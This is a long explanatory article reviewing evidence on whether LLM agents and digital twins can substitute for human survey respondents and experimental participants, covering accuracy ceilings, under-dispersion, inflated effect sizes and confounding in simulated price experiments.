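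Ratto also compared the LLMs with a baseline that gave every group the survey's overall average answer. The LLMs' answers for specific groups were less accurate than this baseline. Suppose 54% of graduates and 46% of other people agree with a statement, and the two groups are equally large. The baseline assigns 50% to both and is off by four percentage points for each. Agents that give 60% and 40% correctly show that graduates agree more often, but they are off by six points for each group. In this case, the overall average is a better estimate of the level of opinion in each group. But calculating that average requires a human survey, so the baseline isn't available to a company that hopes to use agents instead of a survey.

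Elections provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on any survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic data could not have drawn on the results, which weren't yet known. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses, so with only 14 races, one or two could account for much of the gap.

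### Ranking toothpaste

The best-known favourable result comes from market research. In October 2025, PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, a maker of personal-care products, posted a study of 57 American consumer surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a proposed product, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions, along with demographic personas.

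*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o stayed near the middle of the scale when it had to pick a number. The similarity between its ratings and the human distribution was 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then let the agents answer in their own words and converted the text into ratings, using an embedding model to compare the meaning of each reply with that of one reference sentence for every point on the scale. Suppose a shopper likes the ingredients but wants a lower price, and the similarities to the five sentences are 0.60, 0.62, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.66. The method subtracts the lowest value from each and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives a spread of 0%, 7%, 29%, 43% and 21% across the five ratings, with an average rating of 3.8. With this method, the similarity to the human distribution rose to 0.88.

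The study's headline result is that the agents reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. This figure concerns the ranking of products:

attainment = correlation between agents and people / correlation between two groups of people

The correlations are between the products' average ratings. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.724 and its attainment was 90.2%, so two groups of people must have correlated at about 0.80. The researchers measured the correlation between groups of people by repeatedly splitting the respondents at random, and did not ask anyone the same question twice. A correlation of 0.724 means that the agents' averages account for about half of the variance in the human averages. The human averages clustered around 4, which makes the products hard for both people and agents to rank.

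The agents therefore did not predict 90% of individual answers or purchases. The study compared simulated intentions to buy with stated ones. It did not observe any purchases, and people don't buy everything they say they would. The researchers had also tuned the reference sentences by hand to these 57 surveys, so the method still needs to be tested on other products. A correlation of 0.72 could still help a company drop the weakest of ten ideas before paying for a human panel.

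Popular AI also cites a 2026 study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions, in which synthetic and real consumers agreed on about 79% of brand choices. The synthetic consumers were too positive about brands and varied too little. Converting free text into ratings reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

### Why agents with the same persona agree too much

An LLM that always gives the most likely answer could produce both of Pew's findings, the near-universal answers and the exaggerated differences. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would say yes to a question. Even if the LLM estimates these shares accurately, it will answer yes for every member of A and no for every member of B.

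| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Yes overall | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Agents | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

With groups of equal size, the total variance is 0.25 in both rows. A researcher who checked only the overall average and spread would find a perfect match, even though the difference between the groups had grown from 20 points to 100.

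The same mechanism can also erase a difference. If 90% of A and 60% of B would say yes, every agent says yes, and the 30-point difference disappears. This may have happened on the topics where Ratto's models compressed differences.

The purchase-intent study is good evidence that the way an agent answers matters, because the distribution improved greatly when the researchers replaced a single number with free text. But the improvement didn't come from more varied agents. When the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompts, the similarity to the human distribution was 0.91, while the attainment for ranking products fell from about 92% to about 50%. Converting the text to ratings spreads each reply over several ratings, so it can produce a realistic distribution from agents with no personal differences. Verasight's agents also gave probabilities instead of single answers,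 and their party differences were too small. This fits the same explanation, but it is weak support because of the doubts about the personas.

Training after the initial learning from text may also narrow the range of answers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research commissioned *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues. According to Ricottone's notes (2026), the report rates replacing respondents with LLMs as the riskiest use and attributes the uniform answers partly to developers tuning models to avoid controversial positions. The Biden approval figure above 99% came from a model tuned on human feedback, which fits this explanation. A stronger test would compare a model before and after tuning, with the same personas and answer format.

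Another possibility is that personas contain too little information. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, jokes that an LLM gives every middle-aged computer science professor with a blog the same opinions, then asks whether the fault lies with the LLM or with the information researchers give it. Adding detail has not reliably helped, which suggests that thin personas are not the main problem. In Verasight's second study, adding turnout records, a view on tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and a newer LLM improved the estimate of the midterm vote but worsened the estimate of Trump's approval. Prolific, a research company that recruits human participants, reported in August 2026 that richer personas had made its synthetic polls worse. Adding information can also make agents' answers less varied. When Morris and colleagues put current news and an estimate of national opinion into the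 prompt, the agents treated the national figures as instructions and converged on them.

Stereotypes in the training text could exaggerate group differences even when agents give probabilities. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, which suggests that LLMs have not all absorbed the same stereotypes. Morris and colleagues combined GPT with Claude and found the overall error essentially unchanged, which suggests that the two share some errors. These findings can both be true because Ratto's concerns groups, while the other concerns the whole population.

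### Who runs the tests

Many of these tests come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Verasight sells access to human respondents, and its synthetic poll relied on interviews that it says would cost around $65,000 to $70,000. Prolific also depends on demand for human participants. Pew doesn't sell synthetic surveys, but its reputation depends on interviewing people. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) rules out using AI to model public opinion. On a question-and-answer page, Pew accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that even then, asking real people would remain a core principle of polling.

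Sellers of synthetic respondents have the opposite interest. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) advertises a result within 0.7 points of each candidate's share of the 2024 popular vote. That outcome was public long before the study, so data leakage could explain the match. According to the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, quoted on the marketing news site CMOtech Asia, a study of the vendor Electric Twin is some of the first solid evidence that a synthetic audience can replace a human panel. In that study, the simulated answers to most questions fell within the range of the human ones.

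That study also found that the source of human respondents alone could change a survey's conclusions, which makes the range easier to fall within. Some online panels may also contain answers written by AI. Pew calculates that someone running five bots on opt-in surveys, each completing 200 a day for a dollar apiece, could make $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, which gives each participant a single account and fewer than two surveys a month, they could earn about $22. A vendor's claim that its agents match "real people" therefore depends on which people it compared them with and how it recruited those people.

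## Comparing each agent with the person it represents

A synthetic sample that matches a poll may still be wrong about individuals. If the town's health office wants to phone the residents who will ignore the notice, it needs agents that each answer as one particular resident would. Researchers test whether agents can do this by building "digital twins" from people's data and comparing each twin with the person it represents.

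### Building and testing a digital twin

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a large amount of data on each person, through an interview or a long questionnaire.
2. Hold back some of the person's answers.
3. Put the rest into a prompt and ask an LLM to answer the held-back questions as that person would.
4. Match each of the twin's answers with the person's own answer to the same question.
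5. Ask the person the same questions again to find the test-retest ceiling.

The difficulty of the test depends mainly on what the researcher withholds from the agent. The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, asks whether sex before marriage is wrong, and then asks the same about sex between young teenagers. An agent given one answer has a good clue to the other. In a stricter test, the researcher withholds every answer on the topic. In the strictest, the researcher asks about something the person's data doesn't cover at all.

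### Twins built from two-hour interviews

The best-known twins come from a team led by Joon Sung Park, who also led the Smallville study. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each for about two hours, following a script other researchers had written for a study of American life and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the GSS, took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

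The paper first appeared in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, with GPT-4o simulating the participants. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief on that version, reports that the agents reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people did two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the same ratio at about 70% for agents with only demographic personas. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that an intermediate version gave GSS ratios of 83% for interview-based agents and 74% for demographic agents. The ratios were lower for personality (80%) and for the games (66%).

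The latest revision, from late 2026, has the new title, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports plain accuracy, meaning the share of questions on which the agent picked the same answer as the person. It also leaves out 27 of the 177 multiple-choice GSS questions because the interview script contained nearly identical questions. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy of interview-based agents by 2.9 percentage points.

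| Source of the answers | GSS accuracy | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
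| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Agents with demographic personas predict a person's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Agents given an interview with the person close half the gap between that baseline and the accuracy ceiling, and agents given both an interview and survey answers close two-thirds of it. This is good evidence that personal data can help an agent predict what an individual thinks.

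Some of the gain comes from looking up answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues had an LLM check the interviews of 200 participants, and it found that transcripts stated the answers to about 10% of the questions and stated or implied the answers to 41%. For example, one participant had been on disability for 17 years, which implied that they probably had no supervisor at work. Transcripts stated or implied the answers to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. Still, on questions with no such clue, the interview-based agents were about five points more accurate than the demographic agents. They also needed much less than two hours of material, since a random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1% accuracy.

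The twins did less well outside the GSS. On the personality test, scored from 1 to 5, demographic agents were off by 0.65 on average, the same as giving everyone the sample's average score. Twins with interview and survey data were off by 0.47, while people who repeated the test differed from their own first scores by 0.30. In the games, interview and survey data did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.29 with those data, 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 for the sample average. No transcript included how the person would play. In the experiments, the twins with the most data overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

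Three of the authors founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards. The interviews are private, so outsiders can't rebuild these twins.

### The Columbia mega-study

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins, which are agents that each represent one real person. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions over four sessions, which took an average of 145 minutes in total. More than half of the questions come from personality tests, and the rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biased judgement. In the fourth session, participants repeated 17 of the tasks and reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, which is the upper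 limit for their twins. More than a dozen ways of building the twins gave similar results.

Peng and colleagues, a team of 23 researchers mostly at Columbia University, then invited these people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. In all, 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies asked, for instance, whether they would share a particular news article, how they felt about companies hiring by algorithm, and how creative they found an idea. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person's twin, with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt. Some of the study materials were unpublished, which reduces the risk of data leakage. The final version, published in September 2026, gives these averages:

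| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| LLM with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| LLM with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

These accuracies give credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with the GSS figures, which count only exact matches. The LLM with no personal data has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the LLM saw the same version as the person.

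The full twins were not significantly more accurate than the agents with demographic personas (p = 0.37), but they were better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic agents might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All of these answers are off by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. On the actual survey question, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

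The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of the LLM with no personal data (0.175 apart on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stay too close to the underlying model. The lower variation supports this, but the distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because people's answers vary partly by chance, which no twin could predict. In the fourth session of *Twin-2K-500*, people's answers differed from their own earlier ones by 0.183 on average. The GSS study measured agreement rather than distance. Its twins with the most data agreed with the person they represented on 73% of questions and with an LLM with no personal data on 64%. Demographic agents agreed with the person on 61% and with that LLM on 75%.

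Peng and colleagues preregistered the outcomes and the use of correlation. After seeing the data, they added the accuracy measure, the comparison with simpler agents and the analysis of distortions. This left them some room to choose comparisons unfavourable to the twins, though several of them had built *Twin-2K-500* and had no obvious reason to want its twins to fail.

### Why 92% of the ceiling is less than it sounds

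With people's own repeat accuracy of 0.817 as the ceiling, the twins in the mega-study look impressive:

0.748 / 0.817 = 0.92

But random answers already reach 77% of this ceiling (0.629 / 0.817). A fairer calculation starts at random guessing and asks how much of the remaining distance the twins cover:

(0.748 − 0.629) / (0.817 − 0.629) = 0.63

By the same calculation, agents with demographic personas cover 62% of the distance and an LLM with no personal data covers 56%. All the personal data therefore add only seven percentage points, and nearly all of that gain comes from the 14 demographic questions.

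These percentages are approximate because the ceiling comes from the 17 repeated tasks, not from the new studies. If people had repeated their answers in the new studies with an accuracy of 0.85, the twins would have covered only 54% of the distance.

Average error can also hide failures at the extremes. An agent that gives everyone the average answer overrates low scorers and underrates high scorers, but it does well on the many people in the middle. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) checks for this by fitting a line that predicts the agent's error from the person's own answer. A slope of zero means that the agent is no more likely to overrate low scorers than high ones, while an agent that gives everyone the same answer has a slope of −1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), in which LLMs inferred people's personality from their writing, also looked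 separately at people with unusually low or high scores. It concludes that low average error is no evidence that a model is tailoring its answers to the individual. Many of the models stayed close to what one would guess about anybody, and even GPT-4, the most convincing exception, succeeded only in some cases.

### Who gets a better twin

In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A health office that relied on such twins would make more mistakes about poorer and less educated people, and about those with strong political views in either direction, even if the average accuracy were acceptable.

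Part of such a gap may arise because some groups answer less consistently, which makes them harder to predict. Park and colleagues checked this using everyone's repeat answers. For agents built from interview and survey data, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for demographic agents and 3.5 for people's own repeat answers. The gap by income was also no larger than in people's own answers. Richer data can therefore reduce this bias, at least on the GSS, though the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

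Agents in the mega-study also ranked people more accurately, as measured by correlation, on questions about cognitive skills and technology than on political questions or questions where one answer makes a person look better than another. A question about whether someone stays at home with a cough may well be of this last kind.

### Two kinds of correlation

The correlations reported for the GSS twins are much higher than the mega-study's 0.20. But as Peng and colleagues note, Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, not across people for each question.

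A small example shows how much this matters. Three residents rate their agreement with three statements from 0 to 10, and their twins' answers are in brackets:

| | People should wash their hands | People with a cough should stay at home | The town should close its schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 8 (10) | 5 (7) | 2 (4) |
| Resident B | 9 (9) | 6 (6) | 3 (3) |
| Resident C | 10 (8) | 7 (5) | 4 (2) |

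Each twin's answers rise and fall along the row exactly as its resident's do, so the correlation across questions is 1 for all three. Within each column, the twins rank the residents in reverse order, so the correlation across people is −1 for every statement. The twins' answers correctly show that hand-washing is more popular than closing schools, but they are wrong about who is most cautious. Only the correlation across people matters to the health office, because it has to choose whom to phone.

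The personality results in the GSS study show the same problem. The correlation across each person's five traits was 0.86 for twins with interview and survey data. It was 0.73 for demographic agents, even though their average error was no lower than the error from giving everyone the same scores.

The method of calculation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies. For GSS questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between people and the twins with the most data, compared with 0.76 between people's first and second answers. These are polychoric correlations, which researchers normally calculate across people for one question at a time. They tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but hardly by enough to explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.64.

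The difference in what the twins had to predict is probably a more important reason. GSS questions resemble one another and overlap with the subjects of the interview, whereas the mega-study covered matters that the earlier answers revealed little about. The LLM may also contribute, since Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1, although none of the other models Peng's team tried, including GPT-5 and, according to an earlier preprint, Gemini 3 Pro, beat GPT-4.1. Its correlation reached 0.232 with the temperature set to zero.

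An agent built from an interview won't necessarily share the person's opinions on unfamiliar subjects. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they do their jobs, built agents from the interviews, and compared the agents' opinions of new AI product ideas with the workers' own. The agents matched the spread of opinions in the group but not the opinions of the particular person, so Wang and Siu call them "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise".

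### The favourable reading

A correlation of 0.20 means the twins account for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard statistical model that combines many small decision trees. They gave it the same personal data as the twins, plus some participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and tested it on the other participants. It matched the twins' correlation only when trained on about 180 people's answers. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the twins' weakness therefore comes from the data rather than the LLM.

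The twins had not seen anyone's answers to the new questions. Before printing any notices, the health office could therefore use twins to rank residents by how likely they are to ignore one, about as accurately as a model trained on a trial with 180 people. Whether that ranking is good enough depends on how much a wasted phone call costs the office.

The twins replace fewer people for other purposes. XGBoost needed only about 75 people's answers to match the twins' accuracy. The twins' average answer to a question was typically off by 0.35 standard deviations of the human answers, which is about as accurate as surveying ten people. Wang and colleagues examine whether twins can nevertheless reduce the number of people a study needs.

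In the GSS study, a model of the same general type, trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question, was 72.6% accurate, almost the same as twins with interview and survey data (72.8%). However, the trained model had no interview data, and twins with only survey answers reached 69.3%. When a researcher can get several hundred people to answer the actual question, the trained model is therefore at least as good as twins and easier to check. Twins are more useful for questions nobody has asked yet, provided the researcher already has detailed data on the people concerned.

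## Testing whether agents respond to information as people do

To compare two versions of a notice in a simulation, a health office needs agents whose behaviour differs between the versions as much as people's would. Agents that start with the right opinions may still respond differently from people, because the response also depends on whether people trust the source and whether they already knew the fact. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023, revised 2025) cite an example from the team that built the *Twin-2K-500* dataset. In 11 behavioural economics experiments, LLM simulations predicted individuals' answers accurately but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

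### How far a belief moves

When a message contains a number, researchers can measure how much weight people give it. They ask what each person believes, show them the number and ask again. The updating weight is defined by

new belief = old belief + weight × (information − old belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the information, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose someone expects inflation of 6% over the next year, reads an official forecast of 3%, and then expects 4.8%. The forecast was 3 points below the old belief and the belief fell by 1.2 points, so the weight is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. An agent that also starts at 6% but moves to 3.1% has a weight of 0.97. The agent matched the person before the forecast but is 1.7 points too low afterwards. A central bank that relied on such agents would think its forecasts were more than twice as persuasive as they are.

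With data from many people, a researcher can plot each person's change in belief against the gap between the information and their old belief. The slope of a line fitted to these points is roughly the average weight people give the information. The researcher also needs a control group that answers twice without seeing the forecast, because people's answers shift a little anyway.

Starting beliefs and weights need separate checks because errors in them can cancel out. Agents that start at 4.24% and give the forecast a weight of 0.97 lower their expectations by 1.2 points after reading it, as the person did. But if the forecast were 5%, the person would lower their expectation by 0.4 points, while the agents would raise theirs by 0.7.

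An average weight can also hide differences between people. If 40% of people adopt the forecast and the rest ignore it, the average weight is 0.4, the same as if everyone moved 40% of the way toward it. But in the first case, most people have no reason to change their plans.

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) is an early attempt to test whether an LLM's expectations follow the news as people's do. GPT-3.5 used past articles from *The Wall Street Journal* to predict financial and economic figures. Its combined predictions correlated with surveys of investors and finance chiefs. They also tended to be wrong about future stock returns in the same direction as the surveys, which is hard to explain by information about later returns in the model's training data. However, the news wasn't randomly assigned, so the match doesn't show how much any one piece of news changed the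 predictions.

Newer studies vary the information directly. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) gives agents with a household or chief executive persona two pieces of news at once, an unexpected change in their own income and a change in national economic growth. Either can be good or bad, and both changes are the same size (5%, for example), so the researchers can compare how much weight the agents give to personal and national news. The experiment measures how LLMs form expectations. To find out whether people weigh the news similarly, researchers would have to give them the same scenarios.

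A simulated agent should weigh information as people do, even when people weigh it irrationally. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether food and energy prices influence the inflation expectations of simulated survey respondents. Earlier research found that grocery prices push people's expectations too high, so an agent that weighed every price correctly would be a poor stand-in for a shopper.

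### Running a human experiment on agents

The test of a treatment effect follows the human experiment as closely as possible:

1. Find or run an experiment in which people received the information at random, and keep its wording for the agents.
2. Build each agent only from what researchers knew about a participant before the treatment.
3. Assign the agents at random to the same conditions, and question each one in a separate conversation.
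4. Calculate the effects for people and agents with the same analysis.
5. Compare the effects' sign, size, order and variation.

Tests with agents can improve on the human design by having the same agent answer with and without the notice in two separate conversations, which removes chance differences between the groups.

The sign of a notice's effect shows whether the notice helps or backfires, and the size shows whether it is worth the cost. Ranking notices by effect matters when the office has several to choose from. Variation in the effect between people is harder to compare, because nobody can observe how the same person would act both with and without the notice. Researchers can instead compare effects between subgroups, such as parents and other adults.

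Many studies summarise the comparison with a correlation, which can be perfect even if every effect is the wrong size. Suppose three versions of the notice raise the share of people who stay at home by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, while the simulated increases are 6, 12 and 18 points. The correlation is 1, but the simulated effects are three times too large, with an average error of 8 points. If a notice is worth printing only when it raises the share by at least 5 points, one version qualifies, but all three appear to qualify in the simulation. The modeller could divide the simulated effects by three, but would need human data to find that factor, which might be different for the next notice.

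### Predicting American survey experiments

The strongest evidence in favour of LLMs comes from an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 participants in nationally representative American samples. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 469 effects from these experiments. They described a respondent, the message and the question to GPT-4, asked how that person would respond, and compared the simulated answers between conditions to estimate each effect.

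The same team's earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), used a slightly different archive of 476 effects. It reported the 0.85 correlation between predicted and actual effects mentioned earlier, and a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. In the 2026 version, correlations again stayed high for studies that were not public by the training cutoff. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's combined forecasts.

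The effect sizes were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Jessica Hullman suggests in a 2025 blog post that LLM simulations could help researchers choose a sample size for a planned study, but inflated effects would make the sample too small. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who expects double the true effect will recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

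The correlation of 0.85 also pools effects from many different experiments. Part of it could come from GPT-4 predicting which kinds of experiment produce large effects, which wouldn't help the health office choose between two versions of a notice. Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, come closer to that choice. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies and found correlations that were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The office would therefore lose little accuracy by using an LLM instead of experts, but it shouldn't expect a correlation near 0.85. According to Bickley, combining the LLM's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

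GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew found especially large errors in simulated Republicans' opinions, so agents may predict a group's responses fairly well even when they misjudge its views. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Replicating psychology experiments with simulated participants

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, prompted GPT-4 to respond as a participant in each of 154 experiments. They took the experiments from 50 articles chosen at random from five psychology and management journals, and kept only experiments in which people read a scenario and answered questions about it. For each experiment, they simulated 1.5 times as many participants as the original had.

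GPT-4 reproduced the direction and statistical significance of 317 of 417 main effects that were significant in people (76%) and 39 of 83 significant interactions (47%). But it also produced significant results for 72% of the effects that were not significant in people. The paper's overall rates imply that it did so for about 91% of the effects that were significant, counting results in either direction. A significant result in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that people would show the effect. Cui and colleagues point out that some of the effects that were not significant in people may be real but were missed because the human samples were too small. Nobody can tell which ones without more human data.

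The simulated effects were 1.43 times the original size on average. Dividing them all by 1.43 would not correct them, because some were too large and others too small. The original effect was below the simulation's 95% confidence interval in 52% of cases, above it in 29%, and inside it in only 19%. Published effects also tend to be larger than the true effects, so the simulations may overstate the true effects by more than 1.43 times.

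Some of the inflation may come from under-dispersion, meaning that agents' answers vary less than people's, rather than from a stronger response. Psychologists usually divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a notice raises willingness to stay at home by half a point for both people and agents. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points for people and 0.75 for agents, the standardised effect is 0.33 for people and 0.67 for agents. Reporting effects in the original units as well would distinguish the two causes.

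Cui and colleagues found that 97% of GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones, and they take this as a sign that its answers vary less. This is weak evidence, since the larger simulated samples would have made most of the intervals narrower anyway.

Replication was less likely on sensitive subjects. With other features of the study held constant, the odds of replication were about a quarter as high for effects involving race or ethnicity, and about half as high for those involving ethics. Cui and colleagues suspect that training makes LLMs cautious about answers that could seem prejudiced or immoral. If so, agents would be especially misleading in simulations of discrimination, which need to reproduce those answers.

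*LLMs in the Lab*, a more recent preprint, simulated a mathematical reasoning experiment and a social judgement experiment with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. All three reproduced the direction of the human effects, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. Two experiments provide little evidence about which model to use, but the differences suggest that a correction factor estimated for one model may not suit another.

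### Forecasting an effect and simulating it

Researchers can also describe a whole experiment to an LLM and ask it to forecast the effect, without having it simulate any participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, did this for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effect sizes at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

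The method used with the survey-experiment archive falls between forecasting and simulation. Cui and colleagues say it treats the LLM more as an observer, because the LLM predicts how people with a given profile would respond, whereas their own method has the LLM act as a participant.

An LLM's skill at simulating participants can differ from its skill at predicting what they will do. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2026) had an LLM design social experiments, run them on simulated participants and predict the results. It predicted the sign of the simulated effects well, but not their size. In an auction, the simulated prices closely matched economic theory, while the LLM's direct predictions of those prices were inaccurate. How well an LLM forecasts results therefore doesn't establish whether its agents are valid.

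Whether a researcher should test a model's forecasts or its agents' decisions depends on the purpose. An office that only wants to choose between three notices can ask for a forecast and needs no agents. A simulation like Dewberry Hollow needs a separate decision from each resident every day, because those decisions determine who falls ill and therefore what the next newspaper reports.

### Gui and Toubia's causal objection

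A simulated experiment may go wrong even if the LLM has learned a great deal about how people behave. Gui and Toubia illustrate this with the effect of a product's price on whether shoppers buy it. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a human experiment, the participants and their circumstances exist before the treatment. Changing a price at random doesn't alter a shopper's income or what they paid last time.
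2. A simulated shopper has no circumstances except those in the prompt, so the LLM makes assumptions about whatever the prompt leaves out.
3. These assumptions depend on the price, because in the data LLMs learn from, a high price tends to go with other things, such as expensive rival products.
4. Two prompts that differ only in the price therefore describe different situations. The difference in purchases mixes the effect of the price with the effects of everything else that the LLM assumed.

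This mixing is called confounding. In the notation of causal inference, the researcher wants P(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price. The LLM's answers may instead reflect P(purchase | price), the probability of a purchase when that price is merely observed.

To test the argument, Gui and Toubia chose 40 grocery and household products and varied each price in 11 steps, from zero to twice the regular price. When they asked GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details, a higher current price led it to give a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product and more days until the product expired. They then asked the LLM and 991 people whether they would buy each product. People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at intermediate prices, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

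This is good evidence that simulated demand can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence about the cause. The model's completions show that it associates prices with other things, but not that those associations drove its purchases. For example, it might have treated a very low price as a sign that something was wrong with the product. People can infer this too, and an agent should make the same inferences as real participants. The harder problem is assumptions about things the treatment could not change for a real participant, such as the price they paid last month.

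Gui and Toubia also define an ambiguous prompt as one that stands for two questions with different correct answers. Even an advanced model can't answer both correctly if it gives the same reply each time. But it might still answer the question the researcher has in mind, so ambiguity puts a simulated experiment at risk without guaranteeing that it fails. The study of 70 survey experiments supports this reading, because its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones even though Gui and Toubia class its prompts as blind to the experimental design. Prices may be especially difficult because they are tied to so many other facts about a shop and its customers.

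The notice could have the same problem. If the health office sends it to a random half of the town, both halves face the same outbreak. But in a simulation, a prompt that contains the notice may lead the LLM to assume a worse outbreak than a prompt without it. Agents may then stay at home because of the assumed outbreak, and researchers will wrongly attribute this to the notice.

### Remedies and their costs

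A more detailed prompt leaves less for the LLM to assume, but it can also distort the results. Adding demographic details brought the simulated demand curve closer to the human one but didn't fully correct it. Gui and Toubia then fixed the price of a competing product in a simulation of 500 people deciding whether to buy Coca-Cola. The simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than its rival, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers give less weight to rival prices and also consider other factors. Fixing the competitor's price removed one unwanted assumption but made that price far too prominent, a distortion known as focalism.

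More detail can therefore make agents less accurate. When Gui and Toubia expanded the personas in stages from 14 to 30 variables, adding traits such as financial literacy and personality, the error fell and then rose. In the town, a modeller could state the size of the outbreak in both prompts, but this would draw the control group's attention to something real residents without the notice might not have had in mind.

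Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the LLM about the experiment. Their "unblinded" prompt says that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that the customer doesn't know this. It reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, meaning that they gave it extra training, on people's answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some runs they mixed in records of Amazon purchases, which were irrelevant to the experiment and included no decisions not to buy. The table gives the average error in the probability of a purchase, on a scale from 0 to 1:

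| Training of GPT-4o mini | Blind test prompt | Unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blind prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blind prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded prompts | 0.145 | 0.120 |

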